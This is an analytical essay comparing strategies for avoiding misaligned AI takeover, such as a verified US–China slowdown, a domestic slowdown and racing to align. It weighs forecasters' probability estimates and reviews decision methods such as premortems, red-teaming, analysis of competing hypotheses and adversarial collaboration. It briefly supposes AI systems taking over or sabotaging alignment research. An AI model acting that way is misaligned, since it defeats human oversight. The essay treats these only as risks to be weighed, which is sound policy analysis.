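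Kokotajlo's 15% is harder to reconcile with Lifland's 28%. A total catastrophe might be narrower than a takeover, because a misaligned AI could take control and leave people alive. Lifland's figure also covers a range of ways to implement the plan, some presumably bad. Lifland's figure is the safer input, and the choice affects the result. If s is 0.72 in the earlier example, a harmless attempt gives 0.432, and an attempt that lowers r to 0.35 gives 0.387, which is worse than not trying.

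Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Avoiding a takeover is also a modest standard of success. He gives Plan A only a 42% chance of leading to a great future, since people could keep control of AI and still end up under a dictator.

Estimates of Plan A's risk depend heavily on how the plan is defined. Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under a version with strong international cooperation and an assumed ten years for safety work. In the 2026 version, the deal may not last ten years, and its estimated chance of doing so in good condition is only about even.

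The 48% and 50% figures hardly conflict, since one covers ten years and the other covers the eleven from 2029 to 2040. Both concern how long the deal would last, so they belong in s. Lifland's 72% chance of avoiding takeover applies to any attempt at Plan A, and should already account for deals that collapse. Multiplying a 10% chance of adoption by a 52% chance of survival and then by 72% gives less than 4%, but counts the collapses twice.

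If 52% of deals last and all of them prevent a takeover, about 42% of failed deals would also have to avoid one for the overall figure to reach 72%. Lifland gives racing from the start only a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover. If the two estimates rest on similar assumptions, the 72% figure implies that a failed deal leaves the world noticeably better off than no deal. That could be true, because researchers would keep what they had learned and the countries would have agreed to destroy the newest data centres, but it would be false if the deal's collapse started a war.

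### How far the assumption reaches

The researcher Richard Ngo helped improve Plan A before its release, then criticised its framing in an essay, *Selective Optimism*. According to Mowshowitz, Ngo called the scenario an optimistic forecast and objected that readers cannot easily tell which events are goals and which are included for realism. Many other readers had the same trouble. Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement, *Plan A Assumptions*, that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Ngo also doubted the picture of a race with China, and Larsen answered that people in Washington think in those terms. Mowshowitz defended the format, arguing that any story has to pick one path out of many.

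Listing assumptions separately helps, but it does not settle how many a plan may have. Debaters can assume that the American president offers a deal in 2029. They cannot also assume that Americans make good decisions for the next ten years, because that is part of the question of whether the plan works. Alexander acknowledges that readers could be forgiven for wondering where the political will would come from, and says the team's "excuse" is AI forecasters good enough to guide voters and politicians. Those forecasters might exist by then, but the claim that voters would trust them is a prediction that needs evidence.

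Friedman argues more broadly that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy depends on. The United States and China may both fear uncontrolled AI, but they also care about who stays ahead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions the United States is least likely to make. China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Better inspections cannot fix this, because detecting cheating does not give either country a reason to stay in the deal.

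He also objects that Plan A gives each country the other's strengths. America suddenly gains China's ability to direct industry, although Congress, the courts and the states can all obstruct this. China becomes as open to auditors as an American company, although its leaders may prefer weaker AI that they fully control. His objection is similar to Brennan and Buchanan's, but it covers institutions as well as motives. He adds that, according to the project's own assessment, much of the necessary verification work has not started or is behind schedule, yet the scenario reaches nearly complete tracking of the world's AI chips in about three years.

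The scenario's other branches support part of Hamamoto's case. In Plan C, as he describes it, talks with China fail because the US will not let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. In Plan A, the US lets them in. The authors can reply that the branches differ because of a president's choice, and it is fair to stipulate that choice. But comparing the two endings means comparing a government that makes the hard concession with one that refuses it. A fair comparison would give Plan C an equally determined company chief, who keeps the pause going when competitors catch up.

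Friedman cites the authors' 3–15% as an admission that exposes the plan's central problem. That figure alone does not show that pursuing the plan is a mistake, because that also depends on s, r and the alternatives. He prefers to start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, leaving Plan A as a distant possibility. Governments would probably adopt his version more readily, but it might do much less to stop a race, and he gives no estimate of how likely it is to be in place before superintelligence arrives.

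The AI Futures Project has since moved somewhat towards his position. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, since much Chinese progress builds on American work. This plan doesn't need China's agreement at the outset, but it only postpones the bargaining problem, because the US would at some point have to decide whether to stay slow while China caught up. The AI Futures Project has also said that it is open to stricter measures if the political will appears, so its recommendation depends partly on what becomes feasible.

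Recent diplomacy gives some idea of what is feasible now. Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, Campbell (2026) thought in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst dangers. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) expected little agreement of any kind in *AI Safety*. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised against relying on the two leaders to slow AI, but also against counting them out. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* that the leaders of all the major AI companies called for a slowdown that same month, and that Trump responded, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

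None of this rules out a deal under another president in 2029. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and Mowshowitz points out that months of lockdown and trillions of dollars in handouts seemed impossible until the pandemic came. The timing is more worrying for Plan A. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, before the deal in the scenario begins. If he is right, the deal may have to be made earlier, by a president who wants to win the race.

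Supporters of a full pause face the same test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the text of a treaty that could hold for decades, and concedes that the treaty is "not going to be implemented tomorrow". It proposes reaching the final agreement in stages. Staging is a sensible response to a low probability of adoption, but each stage needs its own estimate, including the chance that governments stop halfway and the effect on r if they do.

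### Whether racers would do the safety work

Someone has to adopt the safety work that a race-to-align plan promises. This requirement is easy to overlook because companies are already racing.

*Comparing Possible Plans* treats political feasibility separately from outcomes. In Plan D, companies put at least 1% of their resources into safety. In Plan C, the leading company voluntarily slows down for at least a month. The supplement adds Plan C+, in which domestic regulation slows development for at least two months. The table gives the authors' odds of each plan and Lifland's median estimates of how each would turn out.

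| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover if attempted |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 72% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI effort | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+: slowdown through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead | 10–20% | 40% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

All five authors who gave odds thought Plan D was the most likely path. They rated Plan C, in which a company voluntarily gives up part of its lead, only slightly more likely than Plan A, in which the US and China agree to slow down together. Advocates of racing who dismiss Plan A as politically hopeless but count on Plan C are relying on a plan with nearly the same odds.

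If there is no treaty and no sabotage, Plans C+, C and D remain, and the midpoints of the authors' ranges give them chances of about 24%, 22% and 54% respectively. Weighting Lifland's success rates by those chances gives racing an overall success rate of roughly 33%. A supporter who quotes 40% or 45% for racing has assumed that the slowdown will happen, just as a supporter who quotes 72% for Plan A has assumed the treaty.

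That 33% can also replace the invented baseline of 0.40. Suppose Plan A has a 9% chance of adoption and, using Lifland's figure, a 72% chance of success if adopted. Attempting it would then be worthwhile even if a failed attempt lowered the chance of avoiding takeover by almost four percentage points.

The main reasons to doubt the promised safety work concern incentives. The AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to slow down unilaterally. In its story of Plan C, the leading American company pauses grudgingly and competitors close in. The companies then tell the president that they can use 20% of their computing power for safety and still stay comfortably ahead of China, and the race resumes. The story illustrates the worry but is not evidence for it, because the people who wrote it already thought Plan C was a bad plan.

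Real companies have behaved somewhat better than this. Anthropic has put off its next large training run, and the executives who called for a slowdown in September presumably knew it would affect their own businesses. They also urgently asked for federal legislation, which suggests they do not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. If so, the race-to-align plan needs Congress to act, and its supporters should estimate the chance of that as carefully as they estimate the chance of a treaty.

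The success rates are also open to reasonable dispute, even among the authors. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of misaligned takeover under the scenario's version of Plan C at roughly 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. Greenblatt also gives Plan D a 55% chance of avoiding takeover, while Kokotajlo gives it 10%. No author gives Plan A more than an 81% chance, so someone who shares Greenblatt's view of racing has much less to gain from a treaty than someone who shares Kokotajlo's, and should tolerate less harm from a failed attempt at one. Much of the apparent disagreement about diplomacy may therefore be a disagreement about how hard alignment is.

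Racers can also fairly complain that the table defines Plan C more loosely than Plan A. A slowdown of a single month is enough to count as Plan C, whereas Plan A by definition includes verification and total research transparency. A company that used a full year's lead for safety work, and used it well, would presumably do better than 40%. Racers can reasonably propose that version, as long as they also estimate how likely any company is to carry it out.

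## Red-teaming, premortems and side-by-side comparison

People who know about these double standards can still apply them. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with new instructions. Asking some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference, and they still favoured whichever study agreed with them. The experimenters asked others to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. These participants treated the two studies much more evenly, and their views did not become more extreme.

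In the technique psychologists call considering the opposite, a reader who objects to a study imagines that the same methods had produced the opposite result, and checks whether the objection still applies. Suppose a supporter of racing dismisses a report that inspectors could find hidden data centres because it rests on interviews with only six former inspectors. If he would have quoted six inspectors who called the job impossible, the number of interviews is not his real objection. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) recommends considering the opposite as better tested than the technique in its title, which intelligence agencies teach.

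Imagining the opposite result may not be enough for people who have taken a side. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe experiments by Sauerland and colleagues, who asked people to act as expert witnesses and gave them a letter from either the defence or the prosecution. The letters slanted their judgments. Telling them to consider information both for and against the witness did not remove the slant, nor did giving them three alternative accounts of what might have happened. "Consider both sides" is a vaguer instruction than asking people to imagine a particular result reversed, so these failures do not refute the 1984 finding. But many AI strategists work for a company or a campaign, which makes them more like the hired expert than the student.

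### The premortem

Considering the opposite helps with an existing study, but a plan's worst flaws may not be written down anywhere. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised a method for finding them, the premortem, in a 2007 article. Everyone reads the plan, and the leader then announces that it has been carried out and has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down why. They take turns reading out their reasons, with no discussion until the list is complete, and then look for ways to strengthen the plan. The Uncertainty Project, a website on decision-making, adds an optional step in which the team estimates the probability of each failure. Teams should be careful with this step, because separate estimates for many failures tend to add up to too high a total.

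Klein calls this a premortem. Announcing the failure as a fact gives people permission to voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. McDermott (2023) recalls a class in which Klein handed out the agenda and asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events. Klein was demonstrating that people often stay silent about their doubts when they are simply asked for comments.

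The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. Collins's *The premortem* quotes Klein's claim that a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found a 30% improvement in people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes. But the study measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether they were correct. It also found that treating the outcome as certain mattered more than placing it in the past.

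Collins also describes a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Students who did a premortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The experiment suggests that a premortem can reduce people's confidence in a plan, but it could not show whether their final level of confidence was justified, because nobody carried out the plan and the students did not compare a good plan with a bad one.

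A premortem covers only the ways a plan could fail, so it will probably make any plan look worse, including the best one available. This is a serious limitation when comparing AI plans. A pause group that runs a premortem on Google DeepMind's safety plan but not on its own treaty will end up preferring the treaty more strongly, whatever the merits of either. The remedy is to spend the same time on every plan, and perhaps to imagine success as well. Gandhi (2021) used an exercise in imagining success, the "preparade", in experiments on people's predictions about basketball and fantasy football.

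The results of a premortem also depend on who takes part. If ten supporters of a gradual handoff imagine that it has failed by 2040, they will think of the failures they already worry about, such as AIs that sabotage alignment research. They may be slower to imagine that voters in 2034 got tired of waiting for cures and elected someone who abandoned the deal.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A group can assign people to raise objections to a plan. In devil's advocacy, one member writes the strongest critique they can, and the group then defends or revises the plan. In red-teaming, a separate team plays the plan's opponents and tries to defeat it. AI companies also use the term for attempts to make a model misbehave, but a red team can attack a treaty too. A red team assigned to Plan A could play a Chinese general ordered to hide 50,000 chips, and one assigned to a race could play an investor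 who wants the safety work finished within the week.

In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups came up with more and better solutions when they faced someone who sincerely disagreed than when they faced someone playing devil's advocate. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate seemed to prompt people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. People can easily discount a colleague who is only doing a job, and after hearing the objections, they may feel that they have dealt with them.

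An AI company that wants to test its plan would probably learn more from Nate Soares, who favours a shutdown, than from an engineer playing devil's advocate for one. A pause organisation would likewise do better to invite an engineer who thinks a treaty would be a disaster. But sincere opponents may want the plan abandoned and have little interest in fixing it. Devil's advocates are easier to find and will help fix the plan, so they are still better than no critic at all.

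The AI Futures Project has built something like a red team into its work. Its *About Us* page describes a four-hour tabletop exercise for 8 to 14 players, which the team has run more than 30 times. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The scenario starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence, and a few end in a world war.

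More than a dozen of these exercises informed *AI 2027*, the scenario the project published in 2025. Exercises like these can turn up moves that one writer would not think of, but they are a poor test of the opening position because every player has to accept it. Players can learn a lot about racing from a game that starts near the end of a race, but little about whether a treaty three years earlier could have prevented the race. The number of games that end in war is also weak evidence about the chance of war, since the same team designed them all.

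### Paying for errors and rival scenarios

The AI Futures Project also offered $100 to anyone who found an error in *AI 2027*, and at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind on a forecast important enough to have substantially changed the scenario. It offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Readers who disagreed with a forecast could propose a bet.

At least one rival scenario followed, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, by a writer called Yitzi. The project's round-up of responses, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, welcomes it as just what the team had hoped for, and jokes that it is optimistic only for people who do not want highly capable AI soon. It is unclear how many bounties the project has paid.

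The team has kept revising its work. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new version of its model of how fast AI will progress, and a month later it explained how its forecasts had changed since *AI 2027*. In 2025 it also published a post on its common ground with *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper it disagrees with about a great deal. This suggests that the group listens to criticism, but it isn't evidence that the payments worked, because the team might have done all of this without them.

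The prices probably attract some kinds of criticism more than others. Finding a wrong date takes an hour and earns $100. Showing that a central premise is mistaken could take months and might earn only $250, and the people who wrote the premise judge whether the criticism succeeds. A good scenario takes weeks, so $2,500 is more a token of thanks than a wage. The bets avoid part of this problem because, if the two sides write clear terms, the outcome shows who was right. Other groups could copy the scheme cheaply, and an outside judge would make it more convincing.

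### Checking assumptions

In a key-assumptions check, planners look for mistakes in their own plan rather than relying on someone else to find them, as a bounty does. They write down the plan in a few sentences and list everything that has to be true for it to work, including whatever seems too obvious to mention. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it, what could make it false, and whether the plan would still work if it were. Then they decide what they would expect to see if the assumption began to fail.

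A race-to-align plan that uses a lead to work on safety assumes, for instance, that the leading company will know how far ahead it is. If a rival keeps its best model secret, the company could believe it has a nine-month lead when it has two months. A halt assumes that nobody will find a training method that needs so little computing power that a small, easily hidden data centre is enough. Neither assumption is absurd, but each plan should say what the planners would do if its assumption turned out to be wrong.

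Intelligence agencies teach this check as one of their structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures for analysis. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, defends such techniques because they make analysts spell out their reasoning and examine alternatives. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* offers some support. In a small sample of intelligence publications, the minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes. But analysts were not randomly assigned to use the techniques, so more thorough analysts may simply have been more likely to use them. Some of the publications still left their key assumptions unclear.

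### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known of these techniques is also the one that researchers have tested most. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and collecting support for it. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999) calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Otzipka and Volbert set out its eight steps:

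1. List all the plausible explanations, or hypotheses. More than seven becomes hard to manage.
2. List the evidence, including evidence that ought to exist but doesn't.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Work along each row, rating how well the evidence fits each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, since it cannot help to choose between them.
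5. Rank the hypotheses by how much evidence contradicts them. The least contradicted comes first, even if another has more support.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few items that could be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is, not only the winner.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

Suppose a country has signed a treaty to halt AI development, and satellites spot a large new building in its desert. It could be a hidden data centre or an aluminium smelter. An analyst might rate how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (very poorly) to +2 (very well).

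| Evidence | Hidden data centre | Aluminium smelter |
|---|---|---|
| New power station next door | +1 | +1 |
| New fibre-optic cables | +2 | 0 |
| Deliveries of industrial chillers | +2 | 0 |
| Few guards at the gate | −1 | 0 |
| **Total of the negative ratings** | **−1** | **0** |

The power station fits both explanations, so the analyst drops it. Only negative ratings count towards the score, so the smelter wins.

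That is probably the wrong answer. Suppose the analyst started with no preference, that cables and chillers are each five times as likely at a data centre as at a smelter, and that a lightly guarded gate is half as likely. If the three clues are independent, the odds are 5 × 5 × 0.5, or 12.5 to 1, in favour of a data centre, a probability of about 93%. An analyst following Heuer's rule would ignore the two most informative clues because they support a hypothesis rather than contradict one. The rule would make sense if a single clue could prove a hypothesis false, but evidence rarely does that outside a laboratory.

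The method also does not explain what "fits" means, account for how common smelters and data centres are, or tell analysts what to do when two clues carry the same information. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people using ACH rated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were separate, and making the overlap more obvious made this worse.

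### What the trials of ACH found

In 2000, Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared structured methods with less formal ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that he found ACH offered a significant advantage. In 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues found, in a study with only 24 participants, that ACH reduced bias in people with no experience of intelligence analysis but not in people who had some.

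Dhami and colleagues ran a better test, with 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to learn and use ACH, and let the other half work however they liked. The analysts had to say which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The most likely tribe was the Conda, with a probability of about 46%.

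Of the 25 analysts using ACH, 9 chose the right tribe, compared with 8 of the 24 untrained analysts. The technique did change how people worked. Twenty of the ACH group took some account of how well each fact distinguished between the tribes, compared with 8 of the untrained group, and many more of the ACH group checked whether their answer depended on a few assumptions. But only 3 of them used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the untrained group. Nine of the ACH group reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, while no such mismatch occurred among the untrained analysts whose reasoning the researchers could trace.

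Only five of the trained analysts followed ACH's central rule, which is to count only the evidence against each hypothesis. Most counted evidence on both sides, as most untrained analysts did. The experiment therefore tested a badly executed version of ACH, but this is the version an agency gets when it trains people for half a day and asks them to use it. The analysts were also arguably right to ignore the rule.

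The same analysts also estimated the probability of each tribe. Their four answers should have added up to 100%, but in a 2018 paper that Karvetski and Mandel wrote with Dhami, the average total was 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. The ACH group was also slightly less accurate, though either difference could have been chance. Simple arithmetic helped far more than training. Adjusting each person's answers to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%, and averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers cut it by 61%.

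These results are better evidence about accuracy than about bias, since the untrained analysts were not very biased. Martha Whitesmith tested directly whether the version of ACH taught to British intelligence staff reduces bias. Karvetski and Mandel report that it did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, or stop people from being swayed by the order of the evidence.

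In their own experiment, Karvetski and Mandel addressed the complaint that neat percentages are unrealistic. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six criminal cases involving informants of varying reliability, and used words such as "likely" where the earlier task had numbers. ACH did not make the graduates' probabilities more consistent. Those using it also tended to count a report as support for a claim when the report gave the claim a 50% chance of being true, which supports neither side.

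The trial most relevant to AI strategy is Otzipka and Volbert's, because its participants were assigned a side. The trial asked 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess witness credibility to imagine that they had been hired by the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court. The defence's experts put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the allegation than the alleged victim's experts did, although their final credibility ratings did not differ significantly. Half the participants used ACH, which did not significantly reduce this difference in emphasis. The other half followed the standard German procedure, which already requires experts to consider alternative explanations. The trial therefore shows that ACH added little to that procedure, not that considering alternatives is useless.

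Results from law students are similar. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a case with a main suspect and either training in ACH or general information about biases. Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), a review in a catalogue of thinking methods, reports that ACH had no advantage and that both groups already preferred questions that might clear the suspect. It also describes an experiment by Otzipka with 222 law students in which ACH made people more confident in their judgments of guilt, with no sign that the judgments were better. If that is typical, ACH could make partisans more stubborn by giving them a table that seems to support their conclusion.

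Welton Chang and colleagues, including Mandel and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, had warned in 2018 that nobody knew whether structured techniques did more good than harm. They had two main worries. A technique meant to reduce overconfidence might cause underconfidence, and nobody was measuring whether it did. Splitting a judgment into dozens of cells might also add random error, since analysts could make a mistake in each one. Dhami and colleagues saw their analysts' inconsistency as support for the warning.

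ACH reduced bias in only one of these trials, the small early study of novices. It is still a decent way to record reasoning so that a critic can find the cell of the matrix they disagree with. Training in probability has a better record of improving accuracy. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), less than an hour of training improved people's forecasts of world events by 6 to 11% over four years of tournaments. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) want agencies to combine forecasting methods with the structured techniques they already use.

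### Three plans in one matrix

A matrix can still help people treat AI plans equally, because it makes them ask the same questions about every plan at the same level of detail, but Heuer's version needs changing. In a complete list of competing hypotheses, exactly one is true, whereas all three plans could fail, or two could succeed. A possible failure also doesn't count against a plan in the way that contradictory evidence counts against a hypothesis, because it may be a small risk worth taking. And an analyst can drop evidence that fits every hypothesis, but should not drop a danger that threatens every plan. If all three had a 40% chance of ending in tyranny, that row would not affect the ranking, but people would want to know about it before choosing any of them.

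A matrix for plans therefore lists failure modes in its rows, with a score for how serious each one is. The scores below are invented for illustration and run from 0 (no problem) to 10 (very serious), so lower totals are better. The pause and the handoff both rely on a treaty, and the race is the version in which the leader spends some of its lead on safety.

| Failure mode | Pause | Gradual handoff | Race to align |
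|---|---|---|---|
| Not adopted | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Secret cheating | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Undetected misalignment | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Concentration of power | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Cost of delay | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Other catastrophes meanwhile | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The race scores 7 for "not adopted" because companies might not do the promised safety work. "Other catastrophes meanwhile" covers disasters such as a pandemic that an aligned superintelligence might have prevented, or a war that a race helps start.

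The next step is to decide how much each row matters. These are weights that a supporter of each plan might choose, as percentages.

| Failure mode | Pause supporter | Handoff supporter | Race supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not adopted | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Secret cheating | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Undetected misalignment | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Concentration of power | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Cost of delay | 5 | 10 | 20 |
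| Other catastrophes meanwhile | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results gives the following averages, with the best plan in each row in bold.

| Weights chosen by | Pause | Gradual handoff | Race to align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause supporter | **4.35** | 4.75 | 6.50 |
| Handoff supporter | 5.05 | **4.90** | 5.85 |
| Race supporter | 6.65 | 5.50 | **4.85** |
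| Nobody (all equal) | 6.17 | 5.17 | **5.00** |

The ranking depends on how the scores are weighted. Supporters of the three plans accept the same 18 scores, but each finds their own plan best. Equal weights are no more neutral than the others, because they count a delayed cure as heavily as human extinction. The handoff never comes last, mostly because its scores fall between those of the other two plans in most rows, which does not show that it is a good plan.

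Small changes in the scores would also alter some of these results. If the handoff supporter raises the handoff's score for secret cheating from 6 to 8, the pause comes first. If the pause supporter lowers the handoff's score for undetected misalignment from 4 to 3, the handoff comes first. With equal weights, the race leads the handoff by only 0.17. If each score typically has a random error of about one point, that order would be wrong nearly 40% of the time. Chang and colleagues worried about this kind of noise. Using several scorers would help. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* summarises research in which single raters of intelligence reports were unreliable, and a dependable rating took at least three.

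The race supporter's result is sturdier. If he raised the race's score for undetected misalignment from 8 to the maximum of 10, the race would average 5.15, still better than the handoff's 5.50, because he gives that danger a weight of only 15%. Raising the weight could change his ranking. At about 27%, with the other weights shrunk in proportion, the handoff would tie with the race. Critics can at least argue with him about that specific number, though it is hard to say what evidence would settle whether the weight should be 15% or 27%.

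### Replacing weights with estimates

The weighted matrix has a deeper fault. It lowers the pause's score because a pause probably won't be adopted, then lowers it again for the full harm of delay, which would occur only if the pause were adopted. Secret cheating is likewise a risk only if there is a treaty.

It is better to remove "not adopted" from the list and estimate everything else assuming the plan goes ahead. The table below does this, again with invented numbers. Each entry is an expected loss in points, meaning the probability of the failure multiplied by its severity, on a scale where human extinction is a loss of 100. If cheating leads to a misaligned AI, the loss belongs in only one of those two rows.

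| Expected loss if the plan is carried out | Pause | Gradual handoff | Race to align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret cheating | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Undetected misalignment | 8 | 18 | 40 |
| Concentration of power | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Cost of delay | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Other catastrophes meanwhile | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **37** | **38** | **58** |
| Chance of adoption | 5% | 10% | 15% |

Suppose that racing at full speed, with little safety work, has an expected loss of 70, and that this is what happens if a plan isn't adopted. If a failed attempt does no harm, attempting a plan reduces the expected loss by the plan's chance of adoption times the difference between 70 and the plan's total. The reduction is 1.65 points for the pause, 3.2 for the handoff and 1.8 for the race to align. The pause is slightly better than the handoff if carried out, but the handoff is better to attempt. If the handoff's chance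 of adoption were 5%, the same as the pause's, its reduction would fall to 1.6, the smallest of the three.

These numbers are no more reliable than the scores were. But each one is a claim about the world, or about how bad an outcome would be, so a critic knows what to dispute. Suppose the race supporter thinks alignment is much easier than the table implies, so he lowers the loss from undetected misalignment to 3 points for the pause, 6 for the handoff and 10 for the race, and the loss from full-speed racing to 35. The three plans now reduce the expected loss by 0.15, 0.9 and 1.05 points, so the race is the best plan to attempt. To reach that answer, he had to claim that a race is about a quarter as dangerous as the pause supporter thinks, and she can ask him for his evidence.

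## Adversarial collaboration between rival camps

If his evidence doesn't satisfy her, they can go on publishing replies to each other for years. They could instead design a test together and agree beforehand on what its results would mean. Psychologists call this adversarial collaboration. Unlike a devil's advocate, both sides believe what they are saying, and both sign the report. It usually goes like this:

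1. Each side states the other's view, and keeps revising the statement until the other side accepts it.
2. Both sides name their cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their view of the main dispute.
3. They agree on a way to answer one of those questions, and write down what each possible answer would mean to them.
4. They choose an arbiter, who keeps those predictions, settles quarrels and ideally collects the data.
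5. They publish the result together, whatever it is, and say where they still disagree.

An early success came from a dispute about goals at work. Gary Latham had found that people work just as hard towards a goal someone assigns them as towards one they helped to set. Miriam Erez had found that helping to set the goal made a big difference. In 1988, they published four experiments they had designed together, with Edwin Locke, a friend of both, mediating. Much of the conflict arose because Erez's experimenters had announced the assigned goal curtly, while Latham's had given a reason for it. Both sets of results were sound, and neither researcher could easily have found the explanation in the other's published papers.

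Daniel Kahneman, who named the method, reported joint experiments on the conjunction fallacy with Ralph Hertwig in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig thought the error would disappear if people estimated frequencies and the question was worded clearly. Kahneman expected it to survive in some of those cases. The error appeared with some wordings and not others, and they still disagreed about what this meant. Under their protocol, collaborators were to expect an inconclusive first study and let each side propose another, because people become very inventive at finding flaws in an experiment once they have seen a result they dislike.

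Kahneman worked with Mellers again in 2023, with a clearer outcome. He had reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Matthew Killingsworth had reported that it keeps rising. Together, the three found that happiness levels off only among the unhappiest people, roughly the bottom fifth.

Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock now promote the method through the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania. The project helped fund *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025), which tested three rival hypotheses about politics and resistance to evidence on 6,181 people. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues added AI to the process in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*.

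These cases are too few to show how often the method changes minds, and they probably make it look more successful than it is, since a collaboration that ends in a quarrel may never be published. In the successful ones, the opponents usually gave up part of a claim and kept the rest. They were also arguing about things that an experiment could measure within months.

### Passing for the other side

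The first step is easy to do badly, because polite opponents may accept a summary that is only roughly right. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter check, the ideological Turing test, in which a person tries to pass for someone who holds the opposite view. He adapted the idea from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation.

Suppose a supporter of racing answers the question "Why would a halt last?" as a pause supporter would. The arbiter mixes his answer with those of real pause supporters, and other pause supporters guess which are genuine. They will probably catch him if he writes that AI is frightening and governments will see sense, but they may not if he writes about chip registries and what inspectors could learn from electricity records. Pause supporters would take the same test, writing as racers. The arbiter needs a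 fair number of judges, since with 20 there is about a 13% chance that 13 or more would guess correctly by luck. The contestants should also write under supervision, because a chatbot could probably pass the test for them.

Someone can pass a test of defending the rival camp's view by picking up the right vocabulary, and a person who passes may still weigh the arguments unfairly. Failing is more informative, because a critic who can't defend a treaty convincingly has probably been criticising something its supporters don't propose. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter by Narayanan and Kapoor, has a section on how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another.

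### Eight weeks on the risk of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. In its forecasting tournament the year before, AI experts had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, had put it at 0.38%. Neither group had persuaded the other. Some readers blamed shallow discussion, so the institute arranged a longer one. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the outcome, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

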